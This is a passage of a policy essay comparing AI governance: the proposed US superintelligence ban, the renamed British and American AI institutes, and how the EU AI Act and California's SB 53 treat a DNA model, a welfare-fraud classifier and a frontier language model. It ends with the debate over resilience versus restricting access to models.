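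This reading seems right, and it fits awkwardly with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. Reason's other objection, that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do instead of for harm it has done, is weaker. Governments already forbid people to possess nuclear weapons without waiting for an explosion, and the sponsors compare their maximum penalty of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing such weapons. A law that applies only after an irreversible harm is no use. But the comparison holds only if legislators can identify the dangerous object as clearly as a nuclear weapon, and "could lead to" superintelligence is much vaguer.

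According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), another precursor is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A literal reading might include MegaSyn, the drug-design program that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons. A bill about superintelligence could then cover a narrow system that both the AI Act and SB 53 miss. A defence lawyer would answer that a program for scoring molecules could never lead to superintelligence, so its abilities can't be a precursor. The wording allows either reading, and because a violation could mean prison, the bill should specify which is correct.

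The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. Casar has since said that a much shorter bill, limited to AI that designs better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress.

### What government institutes choose to study

Public institutions also set their scope, often with less debate than a law gets. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

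Most frauds are far from catastrophic, so severity alone doesn't explain this list. The new name suggests that the test is whether somebody hostile is using the technology or whether it threatens the state, but some of the institute's work doesn't fit that test either. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme on alignment, which concerns models that pursue the wrong aims even when no criminal is involved. Its researchers also worked on a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, published in *Science* that year.

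The government can fairly say that other British regulators deal with discrimination and personal data, and that an institute with a limited staff should do what they cannot. But this division has a weakness, because the institute tests some powerful models before their release and an equality regulator normally cannot. If the institute's testers don't look for bias then, the regulator may have to wait until the model has already affected people.

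The United States went further and dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security". In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to assess foreign AI systems and focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Both communities that had shared the word "safety" lost something in the change. Bias is missing from this list too, and people who fear a superintelligence have reason to dislike the word "demonstrable", because an AI takeover is difficult to demonstrate before it happens.

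The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its boundary is of a different kind, because it covers only general-purpose AI. It includes tools such as AlphaFold 3 by classing them as general-purpose, which lets it cover an important danger but makes its scope depend on a classification that another expert might reject. A specialised model that nobody could adapt to a second task would be excluded, however dangerous it was.

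The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and covers a wider subject. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so that gap, which may matter most for narrow systems, will remain.

### Three systems under two sets of rules

The European and Californian rules are easier to compare through three example systems. The first is Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, which the Arc Institute released in 2025. The second is a classifier that scores how likely benefit recipients are to be committing fraud. The third is a language model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by a company with revenue above $500 million.

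| System | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA design model | Probably outside, or only light duties | Outside |
| Welfare-fraud classifier | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Outside |
| Frontier language model | Systemic-risk duties since August 2025 | Covered since January 2026, for catastrophic risk only |

Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the approximation gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fortieth of California's. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model must also normally be able to produce language, images or video, and Evo 2 produces DNA. If officials still decided that it was general enough, its developer would mainly have to provide documentation, and the Act waives much of that requirement for open-source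 models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it has classed the model as general-purpose. The Act's high-risk list doesn't include biological design.

SB 53 wouldn't cover even a DNA model fifty times as large as Evo 2 unless the model's training data counted as broad and its purpose as general. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data, but neither law required it to.

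Lawmakers can narrow this gap by varying the threshold with the training data. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower figure about twentyfold, so its developer would have had to report to the government under the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A variable threshold partly meets Newsom's objection, though it would probably miss a system like MegaSyn, which needed very little computing.

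If someone used a frontier language model to operate Evo 2, SB 53 would apply to the language model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, provided the model contributed materially to the harm. The language model's developer would then have to consider what its model could do with Evo 2, even though the law does not cover Evo 2 itself.

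The welfare-fraud classifier is the reverse case. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud score that leads an official to stop somebody's payments appears to fit. A supplier might argue that the score doesn't evaluate eligibility because it only selects cases for a person to investigate. The Act has an exception for some minor or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people, as this one does. But the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers of systems that public authorities already use until August 2030 to comply.

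Colorado's law covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits but excludes technologies used for fraud prevention. An agency could describe the same score as an eligibility tool or a fraud prevention tool, so whether the law applies may depend on the label.

At the end of 2020, California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims after a contractor's software flagged them as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst later found that more than 600,000 of them were legitimate. SB 53 does not cover systems like this. Rules about how systems are used work only if users disclose that use. A separate state law from 2023 ordered an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government, but CalMatters, a news organisation, reported in 2025 that agencies said they had none.

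Both laws cover frontier language models, but for different harms. The EU's code of practice lists four risks that developers always have to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers should also look for other risks to public health or fundamental rights. The list in California's SB 53 is shorter and has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. The developer of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would have duties in Europe but none under SB 53, because the model falls between the two laws' thresholds. If an employer built a hiring tool on such a model, both halves of the European law would eventually apply, one to the model and the other to the tool.

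### The military exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the exemption reflects the limits of the EU's authority rather than a judgement that military AI is safe. SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, though a state would have little power to regulate that activity anyway.

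It is still strange that neither law covers the use of automated systems to recommend military targets or warn of missile attacks. Systems that recommend targets have been involved in the deaths of identifiable people, and a false alarm from a missile warning system is among the most plausible ways for a narrow system to cause a very large catastrophe. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public keeps its duties for the public version, so civilian rules may improve military systems a little, but they don't limit how the army uses those systems.

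Other rules apply to armed forces, including the laws of war. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording gives limited protection when officers approve targets after a few seconds, because a person is still formally making the judgement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement deals directly with the worst case, but it isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. People who want AI safety to include narrow systems would need to work on arms control as well as AI law.

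### Resilience or restricted access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controlling powerful models should be the main aim of policy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation means trying to limit who has dangerous AI through licences, export controls and restrictions on publishing models. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, whoever has the technology.

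They argue that nonproliferation is hard to maintain because the knowledge of how to build models is widespread and any given ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Enforcing it worldwide would require intrusive surveillance. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few guarded models, a flaw in one affects many people, and a leak can release a dangerous ability when society has no defence prepared. Restrictions also reduce competition and outside scrutiny.

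Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that a model often has too little information to determine whether a request is harmful. An email asking someone to open an attachment may come from a colleague or a fraudster, and the wording can be identical. Email filters, software updates and bank checks have more information about the context, so they would put much of the effort into those defences, along with early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better incident reporting. They point out that tools for finding software flaws have generally helped defenders, who can run them first and fix what they find.

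The argument fits the inclusive view well, because many of these defences work against narrow systems, general systems and people who use no AI. It also shows why parts of SB 53 are useful even to someone who doubts its definition of catastrophe, since reporting and employee protections help with problems nobody foresaw.

The main reply is that some catastrophes leave no time to adapt. Suppose a new pathogen has infected 1,000 people when doctors notice it, and the number doubles every week. International health organisations have set a target of producing a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days. By then, if nothing slowed the spread, about 20 million people would have caught it. At that rate, the pathogen would reach everyone on Earth in a little over five months. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months.

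The calculation exaggerates, because real epidemics slow down as people isolate themselves or become immune. It also partly supports resilience, since protective equipment, disease surveillance and vaccine factories all help if they exist before the outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor want society both to prepare for disasters and to learn from them, and the reply is an objection only to the second. But preparation requires some idea of what is coming, and it is much harder to imagine preparing society to withstand a hostile superintelligence than another pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an AI to escape human control in the way others fear, so the disagreement is partly about how likely that is.

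Restricting access can also give people time to build defences. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a leading model first gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. By this reasoning, even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile. If it delays the spread of a dangerous biological ability by a year, governments have a year to act. The delay achieves little if they don't use it, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires them to.

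Legislators could require checks on DNA orders without agreeing on a computing threshold or on what counts as general-purpose AI, because the checks work whether or not an attacker has used AI.
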